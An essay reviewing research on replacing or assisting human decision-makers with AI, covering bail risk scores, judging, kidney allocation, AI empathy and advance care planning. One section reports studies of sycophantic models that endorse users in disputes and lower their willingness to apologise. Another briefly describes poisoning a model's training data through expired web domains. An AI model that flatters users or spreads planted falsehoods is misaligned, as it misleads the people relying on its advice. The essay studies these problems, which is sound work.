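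The researchers also asked what would have happened if the score had replaced the judge. No court tried this, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits, but these were close enough to be useful. In 20.7 per cent of the cases without a printout, the judge gave a signature bond although the PSA recommended cash bail, and the court could see how these people behaved. In only 9.4 per cent did the judge impose cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond, which left unknown how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. Even on the assumptions most favourable to the PSA, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, without significantly reducing false negatives.

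Whether that makes the judge the better choice depends on how bad each error is. For violent crime, the judges clearly did better if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed offence. For failure to appear, the ratio had to be at least 1.63. Below those ratios, the trial did not show clearly which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The trial therefore doesn't settle the choice for someone who thinks a missed violent crime is five times as bad as a needless cash bail, a ratio of 0.2.

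The figures come from about 40 per cent of the trial's enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method, not as final results. Their measure of accuracy also counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if the bail did not prevent any crime. The early counts include 238 people on whom judges imposed cash bail without seeing the score, and 53 of them committed a new crime.

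### The language model in the trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested the language model Llama 3 as a replacement for the judge. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County, gave it twelve facts from each defendant's PSA file, and asked it to answer 0 or 1 with a reason. Like the PSA, Llama 3 would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judges, and it made more errors overall.

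This is weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, was two and a half years old by October 2026. It had no sworn account of the arrest and no record of how earlier defendants in the county had behaved. Its instructions were to impose cash bail if the risks were "too high", but they did not define "too high". The model therefore had to decide how much risk was acceptable as well as predict the risk, and its harshness may reflect a low threshold as much as poor forecasting.

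No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test with a newer model, and the closest work addresses other questions. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) compared three language models' predictions of reoffending with those of humans and existing tools, and examined whether distractions such as photographs changed the answers. *IBPS* (2025) describes a model trained on 150,430 Indian bail judgments, but it predicts what the court will decide. Such a model can learn judges' mistakes as well as their good judgment, and its accuracy doesn't measure how well it predicts defendants' behavior. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's predictions of reoffending added no explanatory power beyond the recorded facts. Those facts were barely predictive themselves, so any forecaster would have had difficulty with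 that dataset.

### Why New York and Dane County disagree

The two studies tested different tools. The New York algorithm learned from a large set of cases like those it would assess, while the PSA gives the same weights to the same nine facts wherever a court uses it. A poor result for the PSA is therefore not evidence against a better algorithm, and the New York result doesn't support using the PSA.

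The two studies also set the threshold differently. Kleinberg and colleagues had their algorithm jail exactly as many people as the judges did, so any difference in crime came from choosing different people. In Dane County, a local formula had already set the risk level at which the PSA's advice changed from signature bond to cash bail, and that level was lower than the judges' own. A stricter rule will produce more false positives even if its predictions are equally good. But it should also produce fewer false negatives, and the trial found no significant reduction in those, so the threshold is probably not the whole explanation.

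The judges' tasks also differed. In New York they chose between release and jail, and the outcome measured was mostly failure to appear. In Dane County they chose between two kinds of bond, and Wisconsin law told them to consider the defendant's ties to the community, which the PSA does not cover. The Dane County judges may therefore have had more useful information that the machine lacked.

The studies differ most in what the researchers measured. The New York figures describe what would happen if a court always followed the algorithm, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The comparison of judges with and without the PSA describes what happened when judges could ignore the advice. A good algorithm could therefore produce both results.

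A later trial suggests that how the PSA compares with judges depends heavily on the setting. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges also received the PSA in a random subset of cases. The PSA was harsher than the judges in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah. In 52.7 per cent of the Utah cases without the score, judges imposed cash bail when the PSA would have recommended release.

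Utah also shows how much the right method depends on the court. Disagreements with hidden outcomes made up 9.4 per cent of cases in Dane County but more than half in Utah, where limits calculated the same way would be too wide to be much use. But Utah's judges made these decisions without meeting the defendants, using the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, the criminal record and, in half the cases, the PSA. The researchers obtained the same papers, and used Llama 3 only to turn the officers' text into data. Because the judges saw almost nothing that the researchers did not, the researchers could more reasonably estimate how people on cash bail would have behaved without it. Whether the PSA helped again depended on how one weighs the harms. The worse one thinks it is to impose cash bail, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA than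 without it.

An organisation that wants to know whether a machine would help its staff can cheaply copy the Dane County design by calculating the score for every case, showing it to staff in a random half and comparing the results. A lender that wants to know whether the machine should replace its staff also has to see what happens to people the staff would refuse. It could approve a small random sample of those applicants and accept the losses. A court cannot release dangerous people at random for an experiment, so it has to rely on differences between its judges or settle for a range of possible results.

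## Decisions that turn on moral judgement

Even if a trial like the one in Dane County clearly favoured the machine, with fewer needless detentions and fewer missed offences, many people would still want a judge to decide, because jailing someone is a moral matter. Joseph Weizenbaum similarly claimed that people should never give some decisions to computers, however capable, and accuracy figures cannot refute that claim.

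Disputes about moral decisions often confuse three questions: whether the answer is good, whether people accept it, and whether the decider is entitled to give it. A spectator in court may name the right sentence for an offender, but nobody has to obey the spectator. A town may accept the rulings of a judge who was never lawfully appointed. Most arguments for leaving moral decisions to people concern entitlement, while most experiments measure whether people accept a decision or whether it matches what people would choose.

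### Acting for moral reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against weapons that select their own targets. They used cases like that of a soldier who fights in a just war and follows all its rules, but only because he enjoys killing. He acts as a good soldier would, yet most people would rather not send him.

On this argument, when a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, the stakes are so grave that the patients are owed a decision made for the right reasons as well as a good result. To decide for a reason is to see some fact, such as how long a patient has waited, as counting in favour of a choice. Software cannot do this, on this view, because it turns inputs into outputs without having a point of view. So even if a program always picked the patient whom a conscientious surgeon would pick, the patients would not get a decision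 made for the right reasons, which they are owed.

The best reply is that the people who set the machine's rule can supply the reasons. In *AI and The Ordinance of Reason*, McLaren responds to a law professor's claim that laws made by a machine alone would be invalid, because law has to be reasoned and robots cannot reason. McLaren answers that pens and paper cannot reason either, and that this does not invalidate the laws people write with them. The comparison works well for a points-based score if legislators debated every weight in it. It works less well for a language model that weighs two patients afresh, because the model, unlike a pen, chooses the words, and nobody has considered the weights it uses. The objection is therefore stronger against letting a machine do the weighing than against letting it apply a weighing that people have already done.

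If the program's choices kept ten more patients alive each year, leaving the decisions to the surgeon would mean ten more deaths a year, and the surgeon's better reasons would do little to make up for those deaths. Some philosophers also dispute the premise that software cannot act for reasons, because they think that acting for reasons is just responding to them flexibly enough.

### The responsibility gap

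Suppose a hospital's program learns from experience which patients can wait, and starts to put off those who complain least. One of them dies as a result. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The programmers did not write the rule the program followed, and the doctors did not know about it. Blaming the program is pointless, since it cannot feel guilt or suffer a punishment. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for this problem, in which nobody deserves the blame for a harm.

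But somebody chose to install the program. Even if a manager could not have foreseen this death, they could have foreseen that a program that keeps learning will sometimes learn the wrong thing, as a dog's owner can know that it bites without knowing whom it will bite next. Employers already have to pay for many of their employees' mistakes, including ones they could not have predicted. One New Zealand applies the same idea when it requires every agent to have a named owner. The owner needs the power to change or stop the agent, because otherwise the rule only determines who gets blamed.

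This reply does not close the gap completely, because if the manager tested the program properly and watched it closely, she may owe the family compensation without deserving blame. But the same is true of a careful surgeon who loses a patient, and nobody concludes that surgeons should stop operating. The gap is a good reason to refuse a machine when its owners cannot say what they would watch for or how they would stop it.

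Americans seem to care whether someone answers for what organisations do. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each judged 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI. They ticked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Among uses by organisations, one that everybody thought reduced accountability would score about a point lower than one that nobody did, if the other qualities were equal. For personal uses, the difference was close to zero. The same people supplied both ratings, so some may have ticked the accountability box because they already disliked the use.

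### Judges who can be judged

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect machines to become as good as people at reaching verdicts, so they defend human judgement on a ground that would still hold then, which they call "role-reversibility". They argue that in a democracy people govern themselves as equals, so nobody should hold power over others without being subject to the same power in turn. A juror who convicts a woman of theft could one day be tried herself, by a jury that might include people like that woman. Knowing this, she judges as one citizen among others. A machine cannot be a defendant, so when it convicts the woman, it exercises a power over her that neither she nor anyone like her could exercise over it. By the same reasoning, robots could serve on juries once the law could put them on trial.

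This argument is only about who is entitled to decide. It would hold even if the machine and the jury always agreed, so improving the software would not refute it.

Judges are often exposed only in theory to the kinds of decisions they make. A wealthy judge of sixty is unlikely to be charged with shoplifting food, and a man who rules on a pregnant prisoner's treatment will never be in her position. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the law still applies to both judges. But it also applies to the legislators who would authorise a judging machine and to the voters who elect them. If exposure to the law is what matters, it may be enough that the people who make the machine's rules have to live under them. This counterargument, like the one about moral reasons, is most convincing where the rules leave the machine little discretion.

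People can also agree to be judged by a judge that is not exposed in this way. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, expects machines to become common in private disputes before they do in courts. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture he gave in April 2026, reports that the American Arbitration Association already has an AI-driven platform for settling disputes. Two firms that choose a fast, cheap machine to settle an unpaid invoice have given it the right to decide. A customer who ticked a box to open an account has given much weaker consent, and a defendant in a criminal court has given none.

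Replacing judges with software may also have effects that would not show up in a comparison of verdicts. Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, points out that scholars mostly ask whether software could reproduce the courts' reasoning and results. Even if it could, people would probably deal with the courts differently. For instance, a tenant might settle a case she would have fought if she had expected a person to listen to her, and such choices would change which cases reach court.

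### Calling someone suspicious

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that machines should not be given evaluative decisions, because nobody can establish that they make them correctly. He distinguishes evaluative outputs, such as "this man is suspicious" or "this applicant is a good candidate", from descriptive ones, such as "this bag contains a knife". In his view, people keep meaningful control over a machine only if they can find out whether it works, which requires comparing its outputs with the facts. A guard can check for a knife by opening the bag. But if he searches the man and finds nothing, the man may still have been behaving suspiciously, so the search does not show that the machine was wrong. The examples the machine learned from cannot settle the matter either, because they record only what some people once found suspicious, and views of that change.

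A designer can often replace an evaluative word with a fact that somebody can check. Instead of "suspicious", the machine could report that a man has walked past the same door six times in ten minutes. Instead of "dangerous", it could give the chance of an arrest for a violent offence within a month. Someone still has to decide that six times is too many, or that the chance is high enough to act on. Although "high risk" sounds descriptive, it is partly evaluative, since very few people in the highest risk group that Stevenson and Mayson discuss were rearrested for violence within a month. The substitution is useful because it makes the value judgement explicit, so people can argue about it.

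Human evaluations, like those made by AI systems, cannot be checked against the facts. A guard's judgement that a man is suspicious is no easier to prove wrong than a camera's. But people can ask the guard what he saw, and he may change his mind if someone points out that the man was looking for his cat. This advantage depends on the guard giving his real reasons, and experiments on judges show that people in positions of trust do not always do so.

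### Consistency, audit and the biases of judges

The moral case for machines begins with the principle that like cases should be treated alike. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites findings that human judges treated more attractive defendants more leniently and favoured their own ethnic group. In asylum cases, an applicant's safety depended partly on the previous decision, because a judge who had just approved one application was less likely to approve the next, as if too many approvals in a row must be a mistake.

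Lawyers' looks seem to matter too. *Justice Isn't Blind* (Waterbury, 2024) compared matched lawyers who had argued against the US government in federal courts, using more than 3,000 votes by judges in about 1,000 cases. With other characteristics equal, a lawyer who scored 3 for attractiveness had a 31 per cent chance of winning, and one who scored 9 had a 49 per cent chance, according to NPR Illinois (2024). Matching cannot rule out every other difference, such as better-looking lawyers attracting clients with stronger cases, but if even half of the gap is due to looks, it is hard to defend as good judgement.

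A program that never sees the lawyers cannot favour the attractive ones, but it has other weaknesses. The same review lists research in which language models that judged texts gave too much weight to the order of the options, to length, or to signs of authority. A biased program could repeat the same error in every court that uses it, whereas a biased judge affects only the cases in one courtroom, and colleagues or an appeal court may disagree.

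The program's errors are at least easier to look for than a judge's. An auditor can submit the same case to it a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which wouldn't work with a judge, who would remember the case. The test in *LLMs on Trial* (2025), built around Chinese courts, includes details that should make no difference, such as the presiding judge's religion or savings. If the verdict changes with the judge's savings, the auditor has found a fault without knowing the right verdict. This partly answers Robbins, because people can catch some of an evaluative machine's failures even when there is no fact to check its output against.

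Consistent answers are not necessarily objective. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that judges cannot escape their own subjective choices by asking a language model what the words of a law mean. A speaker at a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* traced a model's answers to random and arbitrary choices in its design. Influencing a model can also cost far less than trying to influence every judge in a country. The speaker cited work by Google researchers showing that, for as little as $60, someone could buy expired web domains, fill them with false material and so plant a "fact" in a model's training data.

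### One appeal, put to judges and to a language model

An unusually direct experiment examined whether judges' departures from the rules are bias or wisdom. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave about thirty US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, in which a precedent (an earlier ruling) either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and the papers portrayed the defendant as either sympathetic or unsympathetic. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal, and law professors asked to guess the result expected the precedent to matter more.

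The professors were wrong. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy points but never mentioned what the defendant was like. There were only about fifteen judges for each defendant, so the gap amounts to about seven people. Because the sample was small and the precedent was deliberately weak, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent, though the effect of sympathy is harder to dismiss.

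In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, decide the same appeal. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, the reverse of the judges' results. Law students in the experiment had shown the same pattern as GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), it would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

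That summary, which the language model Claude drafted and the researchers lightly edited, treats the result as a limitation of the machine, on the grounds that experienced judges are generally better than students, so their willingness to depart from strict rules is probably part of what makes them good. But judges may be better than students at most things and still be worse at ignoring whether they like the defendant. Their oaths require them to put such feelings aside, as *Heart Versus Head* (2015) points out. Mercy has a place in criminal law, chiefly at sentencing, but this appeal concerned a point of law, and it is not obvious why a likeable defendant should win it more often.

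The judges' silence about their sympathy is more serious than the sympathy itself. If a judge writes that she departed from precedent because the defendant deserved compassion, the prosecution can appeal and the public can argue about it. None of these judges wrote that. Posner objects to machine judges partly because nobody can be sure that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. That is true, but it was also true of the federal judges in the experiment he started from. The machine has a slight advantage here, since an auditor can change the defendant's character and run the appeal again.

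In the April 2026 lecture, Posner reported that the pattern had held in further experiments. One concerned "choice of law", which means deciding which state's or country's law governs a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without a mistake. This extends the finding to another legal problem but does not replicate the appeal experiment. It also treats following the rule as success. Where the law sets a loose standard, such as "reasonable care", a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion that the law intends her to have.

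Sympathy can sway language models in some settings. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors with different backgrounds and read emotional statements by defendants in controversial criminal cases. The simulated jurors held on to their first impressions and leaned towards defendants with whom they had something in common, and a statement could hurt a defendant as well as help. The models had been given characters to play, so this doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-4o followed the law. But that finding covers one model with one set of instructions, and a court would have to test the system it meant to use.

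Posner accepts that models write polished opinions and are good at spotting patterns across similar cases. He most wants people to decide close cases. The University of Chicago Law School reports that he told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests, among other things, whether a language model would flip the coin at all. It examines which of two patients should get a kidney, whereas Pollack and colleagues studied when a kidney should leave the queue. The researchers took choices that other teams had already put to human participants and gave them to language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

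The simplest set had 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, how much they drank before they fell ill, and how many family members depended on them. The models mostly agreed with most people in favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker, but they disagreed about dependants. When the patients differed only in their number of dependants, people favoured the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

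Models and people also differed in how they weighed one consideration against another. In a second set, 289 people compared every pairing of eight patients. They generally put age ahead of drinking habits, but would choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Others treated one fact as decisive. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. In a third set, models and people agreed closely when more than 90 per cent of people made the same choice. Where people were divided, most models often took the minority side. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to time spent waiting.

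These results measure how closely the models agree with the public, which doesn't establish whether their answers are right. Someone who thinks a kidney should go wherever it adds the most years of life might prefer the models' answers. The participants were mostly from rich Western countries, and real allocation depends on medical facts that the scenarios leave out. It is safer to conclude that the models applied a ranking of values that nobody had chosen for them. A hospital that used one of the models would adopt its ranking too, probably without knowing what it was.

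The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. When the researchers put the same pairs to each model 60 times, between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of its answers did so. This comparison sets many people against one model, which weakens it as a criticism of the models. A single surgeon asked the same question 60 times might be just as consistent, and patients might reasonably want her to be. Dickerson and colleagues reply, fairly, that a hospital would in practice consult one system again and again. If all of a country's hospitals used the same model, its answer to a question that divides the public would become the national answer without a vote in the legislature.

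When given the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly evenly across the scenarios, while the models hardly ever used it. Rewording the option, for example as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models. A coin toss can be a serious moral choice, because it gives both patients an equal chance when there is no good reason to prefer either. If a model always picks one patient, a doctor reading its recommendation can't tell when a case was close, and has no cue to stop and think.

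Training only partly changed this. The researchers retrained four smaller models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people and tested them on further choices by the same people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58 per cent of the choices to 77 per cent, about as well as a simple decision tree built from the same data. So training can change a model's values, and Posner and Saran, who changed only the instructions, may have given up too early on getting a model to decide like a judge. When tossing a coin was an option, the retrained models began to use it, but more than 60 per cent of their tosses came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had tossed the coin.

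### What people will accept

In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published nine studies in which people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked it even when the machine's decision turned out well, so they objected to more than the risk of mistakes. Their dislike was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to giving advice, or presenting it as more expert, showed promise in reducing the dislike, but nothing removed it easily.

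Later work suggests that people object less when the machine only enforces a rule that others made. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), participants read about companies that wanted to keep forced labour and other abuses out of their business, although cheating would raise profits. Some read that an AI checked compliance, and others that a human executive did. In the first study, with 259 participants, willingness to buy the company's shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. In a similar study about a bank, people rated the company 5.24 with the AI and 4.21 with the executive, and they suspected the executive more of ulterior motives.

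The fifth study compared applying ethical standards with setting them. Its 302 participants used a slider to show whether an AI or a person would produce more ethical results, with 100 meaning a full preference for the AI. The average was 46.9 when the company had already committed itself to outside standards and only needed someone to apply them, and 34.5 when someone had to decide what the standards should be. So people were about evenly split on who should enforce the rules but clearly preferred a person to make them. When explaining their answers, 52 per cent of the group that read about rule-making said that moral matters need a human being, compared with 33 per cent of the group that read about enforcement.

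The paper's broader claim, that people prefer AI for checking compliance, is less secure. It rests on the four studies in which participants did not directly compare a human with an AI, and the preference was absent when people did compare them. The explanation based on motives also failed one test. Nyilasy and colleagues expected the AI's advantage to vanish if participants learned that the checker, human or AI, had previously put profit before ethics, but it stayed the same size. Participants still thought worse of the human's motives than the AI's after learning this, so the test did not rule out the explanation.

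Several of the philosophical arguments support a distinction close to the one these participants drew between enforcing and deciding. That doesn't make it correct, because people can be wrong about what a machine is entitled to do, and what they accept also changes with habit. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accepted more of its uses, although the correlation was modest (0.22) and people who already liked AI may have used it more. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was the least accepted of the hundred uses, scoring 1.31 out of 7.

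People can also think highly of a machine's moral advice without wanting it to decide. In a 2025 study by Kurt Gray and others, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on readers' dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Dickerson and colleagues cite similar results, along with evidence that people may discount a moral judgement once they believe an AI made it. These ratings measure how convincing readers find the advice, and fluent writing can make a bad answer convincing. They are still a reason to let a hospital's ethics committee read a model's argument for choosing each patient before the committee decides, provided its members then give both patients reasons of their own.

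## Decisions that turn on feeling and personal knowledge

Some decisions depend on what somebody feels or on close knowledge of one person. Feelings enter these decisions in different ways, and what a machine would need to make them also varies. People often overlook these differences when they call all such decisions "emotional" and conclude that machines should stay out of them.

### Three ways a decision can be emotional

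A doctor has to tell a man that his cancer has spread. She must choose how much to say at once and whether to wait until his wife arrives. The right choice depends on how he will feel, so choosing well is largely a matter of prediction. An AI system would need information about what he already suspects and how he took earlier bad news, and a way to register his reactions during the conversation, but it would not need feelings of its own.

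Suppose a woman has to decide whether to forgive her brother, who borrowed her savings and lost them. Forgiving him means giving up her resentment, which nobody else can do for her. If she was still furious but told him she forgave him because an AI system had calculated that families do better that way, she would not have forgiven him. An AI system could make this decision only if it had suffered the wrong itself and had resentment to give up, and otherwise it can at most advise her.

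A third man is unconscious, and his daughter must say whether he would want a risky operation, regardless of what she would choose for herself. Normally a prediction does not supply a value judgement, but here somebody has to predict his, because his judgement is the one that counts and he cannot state it. An AI system would need a record of what he said and chose while he could speak, and evidence that its estimates are usually right. That evidence is hard to get because patients like him may never be able to say whether anyone guessed correctly.

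### Weizenbaum's objection

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. The response shocked him. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, people wanted private conversations with the program, and therapists suggested automated therapy.

In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people understand one another's troubles because they have lived human lives, with parents, illnesses and the knowledge that they will die. A computer has no such life. However intelligent it becomes, he wrote in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, its intelligence must remain "alien to genuine human problems and concerns". A program may produce the words of a sympathetic friend although nobody has sympathised. In his view, respect, understanding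 and love are not technical problems, so better software would not make it right to replace a person who offers them with a program.

In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, a note from MIT's AI laboratory, Benjamin Kuipers (1976) agreed with part of this. He expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer, which would make it unsuitable as a psychiatrist or judge. But he called that a technical judgement, not a moral one. The difference matters more now because language models absorb from their training text much of the culture that ELIZA lacked. This weakens Kuipers's objection but not Weizenbaum's, since a language model has not lived a human life either.

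Another reply is that talking to an AI may help people whether or not it understands them. Someone might sleep better after describing a bad day to a chatbot, for example. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 employed Americans on support after minor hurts such as rude remarks. People worried less about being judged when the support came from AI than when it came from a person, and they felt better as a result. They also expected little empathy from AI, so it more often exceeded their expectations. The studies covered only minor hurts and measured these effects immediately after each exchange, so they do not show that the comfort would extend to a bereavement or that it lasts.

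This reply is convincing when the only aim is for someone to feel better, but less so when part of the aim is that another person should care. A widow who receives a letter of condolence wants to know that the sender thought about her, and she cannot learn that from a well-written letter by a program.

### Better words from a less welcome source

Researchers can test sympathetic messages fairly easily by asking people to rate them. In a 2023 study by John Ayers and others, health professionals compared doctors' answers to medical questions on Reddit with a language model's answers, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's answers in 78.6 per cent of 585 cases and found them more empathetic (cited in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*). The model's answers were also much longer, and a doctor replying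 to a stranger online has little reason to write at length.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies from GPT-4 with replies from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Both responded to the same ten short accounts of good and bad experiences, and 247 people rated the replies for compassion on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher without labels, and 0.38 points higher when labels showed who had written each reply. The volunteers train for telephone calls, where tone of voice matters, so a written test probably does not show them at their best. The raters were also judging replies to other people's experiences.

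In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether people value a reply more when they think a human wrote it. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, a language model wrote every reply in response to the participant's own situation, but some participants were told that a human had written theirs. These participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than participants who saw an AI label did, and they felt better afterwards. They gave lower ratings if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

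These findings are compatible because a rating depends both on the words and on what the reader believes about their source. In the crisis-line experiment, the model's wording raised ratings by 0.83 points and the labels lowered them by 0.45, which left the lead of 0.38. Rubin and colleagues used AI-written replies throughout, so their comparison could show only the loss from labelling. Sometimes the gain and the loss cancel out. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people felt about equally heard by the model and by a human when replies were labelled accurately.

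Rubin and colleagues traced the label's effect mainly to replies that stressed shared feeling and care. This fits Weizenbaum's argument, because a reader can believe that a program has described her trouble accurately without believing that it shares her sadness.

People lean towards a human when they choose in advance who will reply. In four studies, Wenger and colleagues told participants truthfully who would write each reply and let them choose. Participants picked a human between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, yet they rated the AI replies they received more highly. In the study that used participants' own experiences, the gap was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants rated only replies from the source they had picked, so if they chose AI for easier troubles, the ratings overstate how good its replies were. The human replies also came from strangers, and a friend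 might have done better.

Average ratings are of limited use to the doctor with bad news, because she needs to know how the man in front of her will react. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* quotes one user who found a stress chatbot's "mimicking empathy" annoying and another who thought its message kind.

Software could draft what the doctor says. *Human 2.0*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which AI suggestions helped people express more empathy towards someone seeking support, especially if they had found this difficult. But disclosing such help may reduce the benefit. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice labelled "human + AI" no more empathic than advice labelled "AI", and rated both below advice labelled "human". She would do better to use the software beforehand,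 to practise explaining the scan and answering likely questions. She can then use her own words in the room, and stop when he has heard enough.

### Flattering advice in a quarrel

The woman whose brother lost her savings may ask a chatbot whether she is right to stay angry. It will have only her account, and it may agree with her. Researchers call this tendency to flatter or agree too readily "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on its effects, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third.

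Researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who read an endorsement were 28 per cent less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. The researchers repeated this with 801 people, telling some that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The drop averaged 21 per cent and did not differ significantly between the two groups. Another 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds with either a flattering or a critical version of a model. Those who talked to the flattering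 version were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault after flattering replies, compared with 75 per cent after critical ones.

The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. Participants still rated these replies higher and were more inclined to come back for advice, so a company that trains its model on users' ratings may make it more flattering.

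The experiments did not include a neutral reply, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the conversations about real quarrels, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to make amends. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less.

Apologising and forgiving both usually require seeing the quarrel from the other side, so the woman will probably get more help by asking the chatbot how her brother might tell the story than by asking who is right. The chatbot cannot find out whether he lost the money through bad luck or lied to her about the risk, but she can ask him.

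### An agent that speaks for a patient

In advance care planning, people record what treatment they would want if they lost the ability to say so. These records go out of date, and hospitals often cannot obtain forms that patients completed elsewhere. Relatives then have to guess. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek et al., 2026) cites research in which such proxies misrepresented the patient's wishes in about a third of cases. Some patients have nobody to speak for them.

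To explore whether a language model could help, Sim and colleagues recruited fifteen people over 40 in Singapore. The participants told an agent built on GPT-4o which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from their care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they chose whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency treatment given when the heart stops. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after choosing, and their comments informed its instructions for the next scenario.

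Participants accepted 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, or 86.7 per cent. But in nine of those cases the participant had first chosen the opposite and switched after seeing the recommendation. The agent's recommendations therefore matched only 56 of the 75 first choices, or 75 per cent.

Even that may owe little to personal knowledge. The researchers list each participant's choices, and a rule that predicted the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of them. The comparison slightly favors the rule, which depends on knowing the group's answers in advance, but a difference of three is still no real evidence that the agent had learned how one person differed from another. The result also doesn't show that the agent would outperform relatives, because participants had described their preferences to it shortly before giving the answers it was predicting.

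Nine of the fifteen participants revised at least one preference during a single workshop, and these changes are hard to interpret. The agent's reasons may have helped participants work out what they wanted, which is one purpose of such planning, or participants may have given up their own views because the agent's arguments were fluent. An unconscious patient cannot change her mind again, so a hospital that consults such an agent should be able to see what she chose before the agent gave its opinion. It should also be able to see when she made each choice, because preferences can change quickly.

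Participants imagined the agent drawing out their wishes, teaching them by simulating hard scenarios, defending their wishes as a legal proxy, or making decisions that a human must approve. The study gives more support to uses where the patient can still correct the agent than to uses where it speaks for her.

### A family decides on life support

Suppose Ruth, who is 78, has had a severe stroke. She is on a ventilator and cannot communicate. Three years ago she signed a form refusing life support if there was "no reasonable hope of recovery", and later she talked through several scenarios with a planning agent. Her daughter, whom she appointed to speak for her, thinks Ruth would want life support stopped. Her son wants to wait.

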